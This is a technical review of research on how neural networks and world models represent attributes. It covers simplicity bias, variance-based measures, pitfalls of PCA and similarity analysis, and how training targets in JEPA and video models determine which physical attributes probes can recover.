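Theory does not settle how prominent each attribute will be in a trained network, so researchers have to measure it. In most networks the result would be hard to interpret, since an attribute could be prominent only because the task depends on it more. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, ruled this out by training networks to report several attributes of each input, each through a separate output. The networks learned to get nearly all of the outputs right, but some attributes still accounted for far more of the variation in the activations than others.

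### Simplicity bias

Earlier experiments trained networks on data in which several attributes predicted the same label, and found a strong simplicity bias, a tendency of standard training to arrive at simple solutions. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined pairs of pictures so that one class showed a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car and the other a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. A network could reach 95.4 per cent accuracy from the photographs alone. But networks trained on the joined pictures relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph with a random one made no difference to their answers. On another data set, networks relied on a simple attribute that predicted the label 95 per cent of the time and ignored more complex ones that predicted it perfectly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature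 Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way of finding networks that do use the photograph.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found a similar trade-off. Their network relied more on an easy attribute that matched the label 80 per cent of the time than on a harder one that matched it 90 per cent of the time. It also tended to rely more on whichever attribute a linear probe could read more accurately before training.

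These results concern which attributes a network prioritizes. A network that needs only one attribute performs almost as well in training if it neglects the others, so the experiments do not show how it would represent a hard attribute that it needed.

### An easy attribute and a hard one

In the main experiment of Lampinen and colleagues, the input is a list of 32 zeros and ones (the paper's appendix gives 64). The easy attribute is the value of one entry, $A$. The hard attribute depends on four other entries:

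$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2.$$

The hard attribute is 1 if an odd number of the four entries are 1, and 0 otherwise. Three of the entries alone don't help predict it, because the fourth decides the answer. No weighted sum of the entries can therefore track it, so the network has to combine them nonlinearly. The remaining input entries are noise. In the main runs, the input contains four copies of $A$ so that both attributes involve four entries, but a single copy gives similar results.

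The network is a multilayer perceptron with layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. It learns from 4,096 examples in which the two attributes are independent and each equals 1 with probability 0.5. By the end of training, it makes no mistakes on either attribute in unseen examples.

Lampinen and colleagues then examine the last layer before the output, which has 64 activations. From there the network computes each answer in the same way, by taking a weighted sum of the activations and checking which side of a threshold it falls on. Let $\phi(I)$ be the vector of activations for input $I$ and $f(I)$ the attribute's value, both measured from their averages. A linear regression finds the $W_f$ that best predicts the activations from the attribute, and the share of variance that the attribute explains is

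$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_f f(I) - \phi(I)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(I)\|^2}.$$

They fit the regression on one set of examples and calculate the share on another. For a binary attribute that equals 1 in half of the examples, the share is $d^2/4V$, where $d$ is the distance between the average activation vectors for its two values and $V$ is the total variance. A probe instead predicts the attribute from the activations, and it can be perfectly accurate even if $d$ is small, as long as the activations for the two values do not overlap.

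*Representation biases*, by Lampinen and colleagues, reports that the easy attribute explains over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one around 5 per cent. An attribute's share of the variance grows with the square of the distance between its two values, so a tenfold gap means that the easy attribute's values lie about three times as far apart as the hard one's. The network can still compute the hard attribute just as accurately, because the output layer can use larger weights to make up for the smaller distance.

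Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network uses both attributes by shifting its activations along the line between an attribute's two averages. A large enough shift reversed the network's output for that attribute on every example, while its output for the other attribute stayed the same unless the shift was extremely large. The hard attribute needed a smaller shift, as expected from the smaller distance between its averages. The task was designed to make both attributes equally important, so importance cannot explain why one is more prominent.

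### What changes an attribute's share

Complexity has a graded effect. When networks had to output four attributes of varying difficulty, adding more easy ones reduced the share of the harder ones, while adding hard ones raised the share of the simpler ones. The gap between easy and hard attributes was larger in deeper perceptrons and hardly changed with width. One exception was training with Adam, a common algorithm, and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training. This combination slightly favoured the hard attribute, but the easy one dominated until the very end of training, even after the network had learned the hard one quite well.

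Researchers also disagree about what makes an attribute simple. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of parity attributes like the hard one here, lists several competing definitions, including that the attribute's function has a short description and that the attribute is easy to decode from an untrained network. The easy attribute in this experiment is simple by both definitions. In natural data, an attribute could meet one definition but not the other, and "networks favour simple attributes" would then be a different claim under each.

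To test the effect of prevalence, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on two easy and two hard attributes. One of each kind equalled 1 in half of the examples and the other in a tenth. The network learned all four, but the rarer attributes explained less variance than the common ones of equal difficulty. They put this down to learning order, because a common attribute affects more of the training updates and the network learns it earlier. But some of the difference follows from the measure. An attribute that equals 1 with probability $p$ explains a variance of $p(1-p)d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the network's mean representations of the attribute's two values. For the same $d$, the rare attribute explains $0.09d^2$ and the common one $0.25d^2$, so the rare attribute explains only 36 per cent as much variance.

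Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to read a string of letters and output eight attributes of it one after another, such as whether a certain part of the string matched a target sequence. They shuffled the order of the attributes across 128 data sets. In the last layer before the output, attributes that were output earlier generally explained more variance. The order made little difference in the encoder, the part that reads the input. In another experiment, with English sentences, attributes with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained more variance near the output than attributes with two values, such as whether that noun was plural.

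Image networks are the clearest exception to the complexity pattern. The networks were trained to identify an object's colour, texture and shape, and colour was the easiest to learn. Colour dominated in ordinary convolutional networks, which build up a picture's features from small patches. Shape dominated in ResNets, which also have connections that skip over layers, even though these networks learned colour first. When Lampinen and colleagues added two irrelevant objects to each picture and reduced each attribute to two categories, colour and texture dominated in the ResNets instead. An attribute's prominence therefore depends on the architecture and on what else is in the picture.

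### Why the hard attribute explains less

One proposed cause is learning order. The perceptron learns the easy attribute almost at once, and a linear probe can read it with at least 98 per cent accuracy even before training. The share of variance this attribute explains keeps growing long after the network has mastered it, particularly while accuracy on the hard attribute is improving fastest. To separate order from complexity, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard attribute alone until it had mastered it, then added the easy one. The hard attribute explained more variance at first, but the easy one soon overtook it. The easy attribute's final lead was smaller than with simultaneous training.

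Learning order is therefore only part of the explanation. The other part is that there are several ways to compute a nonlinear attribute, and the measure misses some of the activity involved. The smallest example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two entries is 1. A network could compute it from either of these pairs of activations:

| $X$ | $Y$ | XOR | Code 1: "at least one", "both" | Code 2: "only $X$", "only $Y$" |
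|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Subtracting the second activation from the first gives XOR in code 1, and adding them gives it in code 2. If all four inputs are equally common, each activation has a variance of 3/16, for a total of 3/8. The average activations for the two values of XOR are a squared distance of 1/2 apart in both codes, so XOR explains a variance of 1/8, a third of the total. The rest comes from separating inputs that have the same XOR, which are (0, 0) and (1, 1) in code 1 and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in code 2. By contrast, if a network stored a linear attribute in a single activation, the attribute could explain all of that activation's variance.

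To capture all such codes, Lampinen and colleagues ran a second regression that predicted the activations from the full pattern of the relevant entries. The hard attribute has four entries and so 16 patterns, and the regression fits a separate average for each. In the XOR example, this regression would explain all of the variance in both codes. In the trained networks, a large gap in explained variance remained if the network had learned both attributes together. If it had learned the hard one first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard attribute explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

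The second regression gives only an upper limit on the hard attribute's share, because it counts any response to the four entries, whether or not that response helps to compute the attribute. Even in an untrained network, the patterns explain more variance than the easy attribute does. Still, the experiment shows that the trainer can change an attribute's prominence without changing the network's accuracy, by changing the order of training, and that the interpreter can change the measured share by choosing a different regression.

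### How common analyses go wrong

A hypothetical layer shows how principal component analysis can miss an attribute when the activation that encodes it varies little. The layer has three activations, $3e$, $2n$ and $h$, where $e$ is an easy attribute, $n$ is a part of the input that the task does not require, and $h$ is a hard attribute. Each is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The variances of the activations are 9, 4 and 1, so the first two components account for 13/14, or 93 per cent, of the total. An analyst who kept only those two would see four clusters, one for each combination of $e$ and $n$, and would miss $h$, even though the network could recover $h$ without error from the sign of the third activation.

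Much the same happened in one of the trained perceptrons. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only two components, the network still identified the easy attribute perfectly, but it identified the hard one no better than chance until they kept at least four. Adding easy attributes pushed the hard one into later components, from the third in networks with one easy attribute to the sixth in networks with four. A world model that tracks hundreds of attributes could therefore contain complex ones that an analyst would never see in a plot of the leading components.

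Similarity scores can also mislead. Representational similarity analysis, which researchers use to compare networks with each other and with brains, starts by measuring how far apart a network's activations are for each pair of inputs. It then correlates these distances with those from another network. In the invented layer, the squared distance between two inputs is 36 if they differ in $e$, plus 16 if they differ in $n$, plus 4 if they differ in $h$. Over many random pairs, these three differences are independent. The correlation with a network that represents only $e$ is therefore

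$$\frac{36}{\sqrt{36^2 + 16^2 + 4^2}} \approx 0.91,$$

while the correlation with a network that represents only $h$ is $4/39.6$, or about 0.10. An analyst might conclude that the first network does almost the same job as the layer and that the second does something else, although the layer computes both attributes. Hermann and Lampinen had already observed this pattern in 2020. Their network trained on an easy and a hard attribute closely resembled a network that relied on the easy one alone.

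The score can also be low for two networks that do the same job. Over the six pairs of inputs in the XOR table, the squared distances in code 1 and code 2 have a correlation of exactly $-1$, although both codes compute XOR without error. The effect is milder in trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks trained on hard attributes could look less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy ones. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses two-layer linear networks mathematically and shows that similar representations do not guarantee similar functions, nor do similar functions guarantee similar representations. It also shows that networks whose performance withstands noise in their weights must use representations specific to the task. Such constraints could make similarity scores more informative in practice.

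### Consequences for interpretability and neuroscience

Sparse autoencoders may also favour prominent attributes. A sparse autoencoder approximates a network's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction. In the invented layer, leaving out $h$ would add only 1 to the error, compared with 9 for leaving out $e$. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that these methods could neglect attributes that matter to the network's behaviour, but they did not train any sparse autoencoders to test this.

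Ignoring variance would not solve the problem. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network with two outputs needs at most two directions in its last layer to produce its answers. The other directions have no effect on what it does, so an analysis that weighted all directions equally would consist mostly of noise. They recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and then looking for the representations behind each part of it. A researcher who knew that the perceptron could compute the hard attribute would at least know that a plot showing two clusters left something out. For a large model, a complete list of behaviours may be as hard to find as a complete list of attributes.

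Neuroscientists often judge a model of the brain by how well its activations predict recorded brain activity. Their benchmark, called the noise ceiling, is how well one person's activity predicts another's. Lampinen and colleagues argue that the name can mislead. Two people might compute the same attribute with incompatible codes, as in the XOR table, and that part of their activity would then count as noise. A model could reach the ceiling and still lack the attribute. They also suggest that very different AI models may all share the simplest attributes, which could help explain why they predict brain activity about equally well. This is speculative, because nobody has shown that brains favour simple attributes the way these networks do.

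Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that "bias" may not be the right word, since the differences in variance reflect real differences in how the network computes the attributes. They keep the word because common analyses lead to biased conclusions either way. An attribute's prominence can also affect how much new classifiers rely on it. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the perceptron's activations to predict a label that both attributes predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both attributes equally when both were weak predictors, but mainly on the easy one when both were strong.

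### Small networks and planted attributes

The perceptrons have only tens of thousands of weights, and the transformers have four layers in each half. Lampinen and colleagues chose the attributes, made them independent and trained the networks to report each one. A model that predicts text or video isn't given a list of attributes to report, and the attributes in its data are usually correlated. The tenfold gap was measured in one network for one pair of attributes, and there is no reason to expect the same figure in a large world model.

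Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied a more realistic case, a 50-layer ResNet that classifies photographs. They extracted 10,000 features from its last layer before the output and rated a feature as simpler if a linear probe could read it from earlier layers. The network learned simple features first, which fits the small experiments. But complex features also tended to matter less to its decisions, so we cannot tell from this network whether a feature's prominence can differ from its importance at that scale. They also found the features by minimizing the squared error in reconstructing the activations, which could itself miss complex features with little variance.

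## Experiments that change what the model is trained to predict

To find out how much the prediction task shapes a world model, researchers can train several versions on the same data and change only what each must predict. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, using a simulated environment called PokeWorld. Their models could easily fail to represent an attribute they received as input but did not have to predict.

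### Objects that look the same but move differently

In PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object around a two-dimensional arena. All objects look identical, but their mass, drag and contact stiffness vary from one episode to the next. The acceleration of an object with velocity $\mathbf{v}$ is

$$\dot{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{k\,d^{3/2}\,\mathbf{n} + \mathbf{f}_w}{m} - \gamma\,\mathbf{v},$$

where $m$ is the mass, $\gamma$ the drag and $k$ the stiffness. The contact force, $k\,d^{3/2}$, depends on the depth $d$ to which the finger presses into the object and acts in the direction $\mathbf{n}$. The force from the walls is $\mathbf{f}_w$.

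Each attribute affects a different part of the motion. When an object glides freely, its speed falls as $e^{-\gamma t}$, whatever its mass. Mass determines how much a given push changes the object's velocity. Stiffness mostly affects the force on the finger. Suppose the finger hits a resting object in a perfectly elastic collision with no other forces. Conservation of energy and momentum then determines the object's final speed, which doesn't depend on the stiffness $k$. The energy stored at greatest compression is $\tfrac{2}{5}k d^{5/2}$, so the peak force grows as $k^{2/5}$. The stiffest objects in PokeWorld are 12 times as stiff as the softest, so they would produce a peak force about 2.7 times as high and leave at the same speed.

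The simulator provides a small greyscale image at every step, along with the finger's position and velocity (its proprioception) and touch readings that include the peak force. A probe might fail because the attribute cannot be inferred from these data. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a separate recurrent network to estimate each attribute directly from 16 steps of sensor readings and actions. They call its $R^2$ score the recovery reference, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. Another method could do better, since the reference comes from a single network.

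### Touch as an input and touch as a target

The world models are JEPAs with about five million parameters. An encoder turns each step's observations into an embedding $z_t$, and a transformer summarises the history into a latent state. From this state, separate output layers, called heads, predict the embeddings 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some versions also have to predict future sensor readings. Training minimises

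$$L_{\text{embeddings}} + L_{\text{sensors}} + \lambda G.$$

The first two terms are weighted sums of squared prediction errors, one for the embeddings and one for whichever sensors the model has to predict. $G$ is the Gaussian term that LeWorldModel also uses to prevent collapse, and $\lambda$ is its weight. All versions use the same data, architecture and amount of computation.

Tan and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the latent state, using stretches of film in which the finger touched the object. The table gives the average $R^2$ over three training runs.

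| Inputs | Sensors to predict | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, proprioception, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Proprioception | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Proprioception, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, proprioception, touch | Proprioception, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
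| Recovery reference, all sensors | | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

A probe cannot recover stiffness at all from the model in the second row, even though that model receives every touch reading. The model in the fourth row never receives touch but is trained to predict it, and its stiffness score is 0.43. Small nonlinear probes gave the same pattern, so the second-row model has not just stored stiffness in a slightly more complicated form.

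The squared error explains the difference. The best prediction under this error is the average of the outcomes that remain possible given the latent state, so an attribute can reduce the error only if knowing it changes that average. Stiffness hardly changes where the object goes, so knowing it barely improves predictions of future images, but it changes the expected peak force a lot. In a further test with one training run per setting, Tan and colleagues varied how much errors during contact counted towards the touch loss. As they lowered this weight from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the stiffness score fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. The scores for mass and drag changed much less.

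The model that sees only images and predicts touch scores 0.43 for stiffness, even though the recovery reference from images and actions alone is −0.03. The reference network received only the object's trajectory extracted from the images. The images also show the finger, and how deeply it presses into the object under a known force could reveal the stiffness. References of this kind can therefore understate the information available to a model.

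### Predicting further ahead

The trainer also chooses how far ahead the model must predict. An object moving at 0.6 units per second shifts by only 0.03 units in one PokeWorld step, a third of its own radius, so a model can predict the next frame quite well by assuming the object stays still. Over 16 steps this no longer works, and the model must account for the object's velocity.

Tan and colleagues compared models that take only images as input and predict only embeddings. With a single head that predicted the next step, the probe scored 0.85 for position and 0.30 for velocity. With three heads that predicted 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead, it scored 0.99 and 0.64. Under a stronger Gaussian term, the position score was 0.05 with the single head and 0.90 with the three heads. Part of these gains could come from having more heads, so the team also trained models with three heads that all predicted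 the next step. For these models, under the weaker Gaussian term, the probe scored 0.91 for position and 0.39 for velocity, so most of the gain in velocity came from the longer horizon.

### The slope ratio

To test whether a model's forecasts depend on an attribute, Tan and colleagues measured how much the forecast changes with the attribute and how much the true outcome does. They fitted one regression to the forecasts $\hat{y}$ and another to the simulator's outcomes $y$, holding the starting state and the other attributes constant in both. The slope ratio for attribute $\theta$ is

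$$S = \frac{\beta_{\hat{y}\mid\theta}}{\beta_{y\mid\theta}},$$

the slope for the forecasts divided by the slope for the outcomes. Suppose that one extra unit of drag shortens a glide by 10 centimetres. If the forecast also shortens by 10 centimetres, $S$ is 1. If it shortens by 2 centimetres, $S$ is 0.2, and if it gets longer, $S$ is negative.

A model's forecasts can correctly reflect an attribute that probes recover poorly, as happens with drag. In the contact data, probes for drag reach only about a third of the reference score. On pure glides, the reference network recovers drag almost perfectly from images. A linear probe on the model that receives and predicts every sensor does better on these glides than in the contact data, but still falls well short of the reference network. The same model's forecasts of how far the object will glide have a slope ratio of 1.04, almost exactly what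 the physics requires.

Conversely, Tan and colleagues gave another model extra training targets in which each attribute appears in a simple form, such as the change in the logarithm of the speed, which is proportional to drag. A probe could then read drag on glides almost perfectly, but the model's forecast glides became longer as drag increased, when they should have become shorter.

More demanding tests started at the moment an attribute begins to matter. For mass, the models had to predict how much further a resting object would move with a push than with no force. For stiffness, they had to predict the difference in peak force between pushing and retreating. For drag, they had to predict the motion of an object the finger had just released. All three models in the next table also received the object's position and velocity.

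| Attribute | Measure | Baseline | With extra targets | Given the true attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Probe $R^2$ | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| | Slope ratio | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness | Probe $R^2$ | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| | Slope ratio | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag | Probe $R^2$ | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| | Slope ratio | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The extra targets made mass and drag much easier to read but changed the forecasts far less. The error in the predicted effect of a push did not fall. The results for stiffness were better, probably because the models already had to predict peak force. The drag result also limits the finding on glides. A model that has just been shown an object slowing down may be able to extrapolate the slowing without representing drag as a separate quantity. In the release test, where the glide has not started, the forecasts hardly depend on drag.

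Tan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the prediction head's training objective. They froze the trained models and fitted new heads to predict the result of a push. Embedding heads learned to match the future embedding, while displacement heads learned to match the push's effect on the object's displacement. For the model with extra targets, the displacement head reduced the error from 0.34 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 means predicting no effect. Giving the embedding head the true attributes barely helped. The displacement head also reached an error of 0.19 on the baseline model, but its slope ratio for mass was only 0.06, compared with 0.60 on the model with extra targets. Low error alone therefore did not show that the forecasts used mass. They used it to a large extent only when information about mass was available and the head was trained to predict the effect.

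### Force in real robot data

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison of inputs and targets on RH20T, a dataset of recordings of real robots handling objects. RH20T has no labels for mass or stiffness, so they tested whether a probe could recover the force at the robot's wrist. They tested the probes on tasks that were not in the models' training data.

| Inputs | Sensors to predict | Current force, $R^2$ | Force 0.4 seconds later, $R^2$ |
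|---|---|---|---|
| Images | None | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Images | Pose, force | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Images, pose, force | None | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Images, pose, force | Pose, force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Images, pose, force | Untrained network | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The third row is striking because this model receives the force directly. A probe can read the force even from a network with random weights, but training on embeddings alone made it unreadable. Adding force to the targets prevented this. The resulting model scores 0.88 for current force, slightly below the untrained network, so this score reflects information the model kept from its input. Its score for future force is better evidence of learning, because it beats the untrained network's score and matches that of a recurrent network trained on the raw sensor history.

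The result in the second row differs from the one in PokeWorld, where predicting touch from images was enough to make stiffness readable. A small greyscale image of a real robot may not show how hard the robot is pressing, and a prediction target cannot make a model represent an attribute that its inputs do not reveal.

### Training a model on the state itself

If prediction leaves out an attribute that a robot needs, the trainer can make that attribute a training target. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this with the LeWorldModel architecture on a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. They first looked at yaw, the gripper's rotation about one axis. With forward prediction alone, the correlation $r$ between a probe's estimates and the true yaw was at most 0.11. Making the model also predict the robot's action from two successive embeddings did not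 help. When they added what they call physical state grounding, the correlation rose to 0.98.

Grounding adds two heads that are used only in training. A small head recovers the robot's joint angles, gripper state and gripper pose from a single embedding. A second head recovers the change in joint angles from a pair of embeddings up to three steps apart. The result for yaw is unsurprising in itself, because the first head trains the embedding to encode the gripper's pose. But it shows that the camera images contained the yaw, and that training on forward prediction had left the probes unable to recover it.

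Planning also improved. Yan and colleagues froze the embeddings and trained a planner to choose actions that would reach a goal. After five passes through the data it succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time with grounding and 80.7 per cent without. They then removed one part of the grounding at a time:

| Training | Average correlation for the robot's state | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.94 | 95.0% |
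| Without the state head | 0.69 | 93.3% |
| Without the change head | 0.93 | 81.3% |

The state head made the attributes readable but contributed little to planning, and the change head did the opposite. This planner picks an action by comparing the current embedding with that of the goal, so it makes sense that embeddings whose differences reflect physical changes would help. *JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that training a model to output physical state directly made position easier to decode, without comparable gains in forecasting or control.

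In a Rubik's Cube experiment, training models to predict the cube's state improved both their representation of it and their use of that representation. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers to solve a small cube with four squares on each face. Each model reads the colours of all 24 squares and outputs the moves that solve the cube. The first group had ordinary next-token training, which rewards only the right moves, so these models never saw the colours after each move and had to track them internally if they needed them. A second group first learned to predict all 24 colours after every move in random sequences, and then learned to solve cubes. A third group learned both tasks together.

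Linear probes read the colours more accurately from the second and third groups. Gupta and colleagues also overwrote the activations that encode one cube with values for another, choosing pairs of cubes with no good next move in common. Models trained on the colours switched to a good move for the new cube more often, which is evidence that they relied more on their representation of the cube's state.

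Those models also gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on cubes that take many moves to solve. The second group did best overall, but it had an extra training stage with extra data. The third group is a fairer comparison with ordinary training because it used the same cubes, though it still had additional labels. Gupta and colleagues describe the work as in progress, with one model and one task. Their objective treats all 24 squares alike, so the results show that a trainer can strengthen a whole world model, but not that one attribute gains at the expense of another.

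### Pixels and embeddings

Most developers of video models do not have the true state to train on, so they choose between predicting pixels and predicting embeddings. The two objectives tend to favour different attributes.

Pixel error can be extremely biased towards attributes that cover a large area. In an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a ball might cover 5 by 5 pixels and differ in brightness from the table by 1. If a model gets the overall lighting wrong by 0.1, which is barely visible, the squared error is $10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$. If it leaves out the ball, the error is only 25. If it draws the ball in the wrong place, the error is 50, because 25 pixels lack a ball and another 25 wrongly contain one. A model that is unsure where the ball is therefore does better to leave it out.

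Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether the top principal components, which a linear network learns when it reconstructs images, are useful for recognising objects. A classifier trained on small photographs reached 45 per cent accuracy when the photographs were filtered to keep only the top components, which explained 90 per cent of the pixel variance, and 55 per cent when they kept only the bottom components, which explained 20 per cent. Nonlinear networks trained to reconstruct images also learned the top components first and could learn the others with longer training. On images without a background, though, reconstruction and recognition needed much the same information, so the conflict between them depends on the data as well as the objective.

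A model trained to predict embeddings can leave out a busy background. *VJEPA* (2026) compares this training with reconstructing the input, using a signal mixed with noise. At the strongest noise level, a network trained to reconstruct its input recovered the noise ($R^2$ of 0.62) better than the signal (about 0.50). Models that predicted embeddings still recovered the signal well.

This advantage can disappear when the background stays the same. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) trained models on films of a dot moving over a noisy background. When the noise changed in every frame, a probe could find the dot in the JEPAs' embeddings. When each film had a fixed background, the probe could not, although pixel reconstruction still worked at most noise levels. An encoder can reduce the prediction error to zero by encoding only the background,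 because the embedding then stays constant throughout the film. Backgrounds differ between films, so the embeddings also vary enough to satisfy the terms that prevent collapse. The paper suggests that a model trained on dashboard videos might learn cloud patterns and neglect the traffic.

*H-JEPA* (2026) points out that the argument shows only that an encoder can reach zero loss by storing just the background, not that training tends to produce such an encoder. An encoder that stores the dot's position can also make perfect predictions if the model knows how the dot will move.

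In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training can nevertheless lead to such a solution. They used a simple version of Pong with a ball, two bats and a score. Not counting velocities, the game's state is six numbers, and the embedding has 192, so it had room for the whole state. The table gives the error of a powerful nonlinear probe, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

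| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| Model trained to identify actions | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

In Pong, LeWorldModel kept only one of three attributes, the slowly changing score, although a probe could read all three from a model with random weights. A model trained to identify the player's actions kept only the bats, which those actions control. MotionJEPA, which adds a target based on the difference between successive frames, kept all three. Better settings fixed LeWorldModel's failure in Pong, but not in two more complex games. In one of these, a dinosaur-jumping game, the probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 and later returned to 1.0. The training loss did not reflect this increase.

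Models are even less likely to retain an attribute that changes unpredictably. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) tested a two-valued cue that changed at random but determined which action would earn a reward. After training on four objectives that did not involve the reward, a probe recovered the cue with an accuracy of about 0.51, barely above chance. Training on the reward raised the accuracy to 1.00. Pixel reconstruction also kept the cue, along with all the irrelevant distractors.

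Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that predictability alone does not settle an attribute's fate, because attributes can help to predict each other. They prove that, under idealised training, a JEPA selects the set of attributes $S$ whose present values $Y_t(S)$ carry the most information about their own next values,

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

among all sets that take up the amount of information the latent state is meant to hold. Suppose a traffic light turns red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist moves at the next step only if the light is green now. The light alone carries no information about its own future, and neither does the cyclist alone. Together they carry one bit, because the present light determines the cyclist's next move. The pair therefore beats two unrelated random attributes, which carry none. But it would still lose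 to a fixed background with two bits of detail, which predicts itself completely.

Levy and colleagues tested this with pairs of images and a random two-valued light. One of the images changed at each step, and the light became easier to read as the experimenters made it a better guide to which image changed. In another experiment, with a single training run per setting, they trained the model to reconstruct one image. This also made a second image easier to read if the first helped to predict it, and often made unrelated images harder to read. Adding a training target for one attribute can therefore unintentionally make others easier or harder to read.

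### From small simulations to large models

The PokeWorld models differ only in what they were trained to predict, so that difference must be what made stiffness readable. But stiffness barely affects an object's path because of the equation of motion, not because of anything the trainer decided. The trainer chooses the targets, and the physics of the environment determines which attributes help to predict them. A different trainer whose model also predicted only images would have had the same problem with stiffness.

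Natural data could weaken this effect. PokeWorld objects all look the same, but a sponge and a brick do not, so a model of real scenes could get some information about stiffness from an object's appearance. It might represent the material to predict images, and a probe could then read stiffness from it without any touch data. But real scenes also contain far more attributes than these experiments do, and those attributes compete for the same latent state. Levy and colleagues created this competition artificially by limiting the latent state to three numbers.

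The scores also depend on technical settings. When Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of the Gaussian term from 0.3 to 0.005, the stiffness score of the model that receives and predicts every sensor rose from 0.13 to 0.57, again with one training run per setting. They acknowledge that larger visual models may make more attributes readable by default. Training choices can even change which physical law a transformer learns, and transfer tests can reveal the difference. To find out whether the effects of targets and horizons persist in large models, researchers would have to retrain a large video model with a single target changed. That would take far more computation than training a PokeWorld model, which takes about seven minutes on one graphics processor.

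## Tests in which two attributes conflict

To find out which of two attributes has priority, researchers train a model on data in which the two always occur together, then test it on inputs that separate them. Experiments on simplicity bias used this method with image classifiers, and more recent experiments use it with video models and physical rules.

### The logic of the test

Suppose that every training film shows either a red ball or a blue square, and a new film opens with a red square. If the model turns it into a red ball, it has kept the colour and changed the shape to match the training films, so colour has priority. If the model turns it into a blue square, shape has priority. The model can also leave the red square as it is, which is physically correct and means that neither attribute overrode the other. A classifier that must give each picture a single label does not have this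 option.

The result reflects the model's inductive bias only if both attributes predicted outcomes equally reliably in training. Otherwise the model might follow one simply because it was the more reliable predictor. The experimenters also need a control without a conflict, since a model might distort large squares whatever their colour.

Differences in size and colour are hard to compare because they have no common scale. If the sizes in a test differed by 1 per cent, a model would probably rely on colour, but if the colours were two almost identical shades of red, it might rely on size. A conflict test therefore ranks only particular pairs of values, and ranking the attributes themselves requires evidence from many values.

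Conflict tests also look only at outputs, so they do not show where inside a video model a quantity such as speed is stored.

### A ranking of attributes in video models

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, used conflict tests to rank four attributes. They built a two-dimensional simulator in which simple coloured shapes obey classical mechanics. In the conflict-test videos, one object crosses a plain background at a constant horizontal velocity. Each video lasts 3.2 seconds, has 32 frames of 128 by 128 pixels, and shows a world 10 units wide.

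The models are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from training examples and generate a film by removing noise step by step, starting from pure noise. Kang and colleagues trained models with between 22 and 456 million parameters from scratch on films compressed by a separate, already trained encoder, which they kept fixed. In these experiments, the models receive the first three frames, which are enough to show the object's velocity, and generate the rest.

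When the sizes and velocities were within the training range, a large model's average velocity error was 0.012, close to the 0.010 error that comes from measuring velocity in the films. Outside that range the error rose to 0.427, and neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced it. When a model trained on slow balls (1.0 to 1.25 units per second) and fast balls (3.75 to 4.0) saw a ball at an intermediate velocity, it tended to shift the ball's velocity towards one of the two trained ranges. Another model, trained on fast balls moving in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitate the most similar training film instead of applying a general law.

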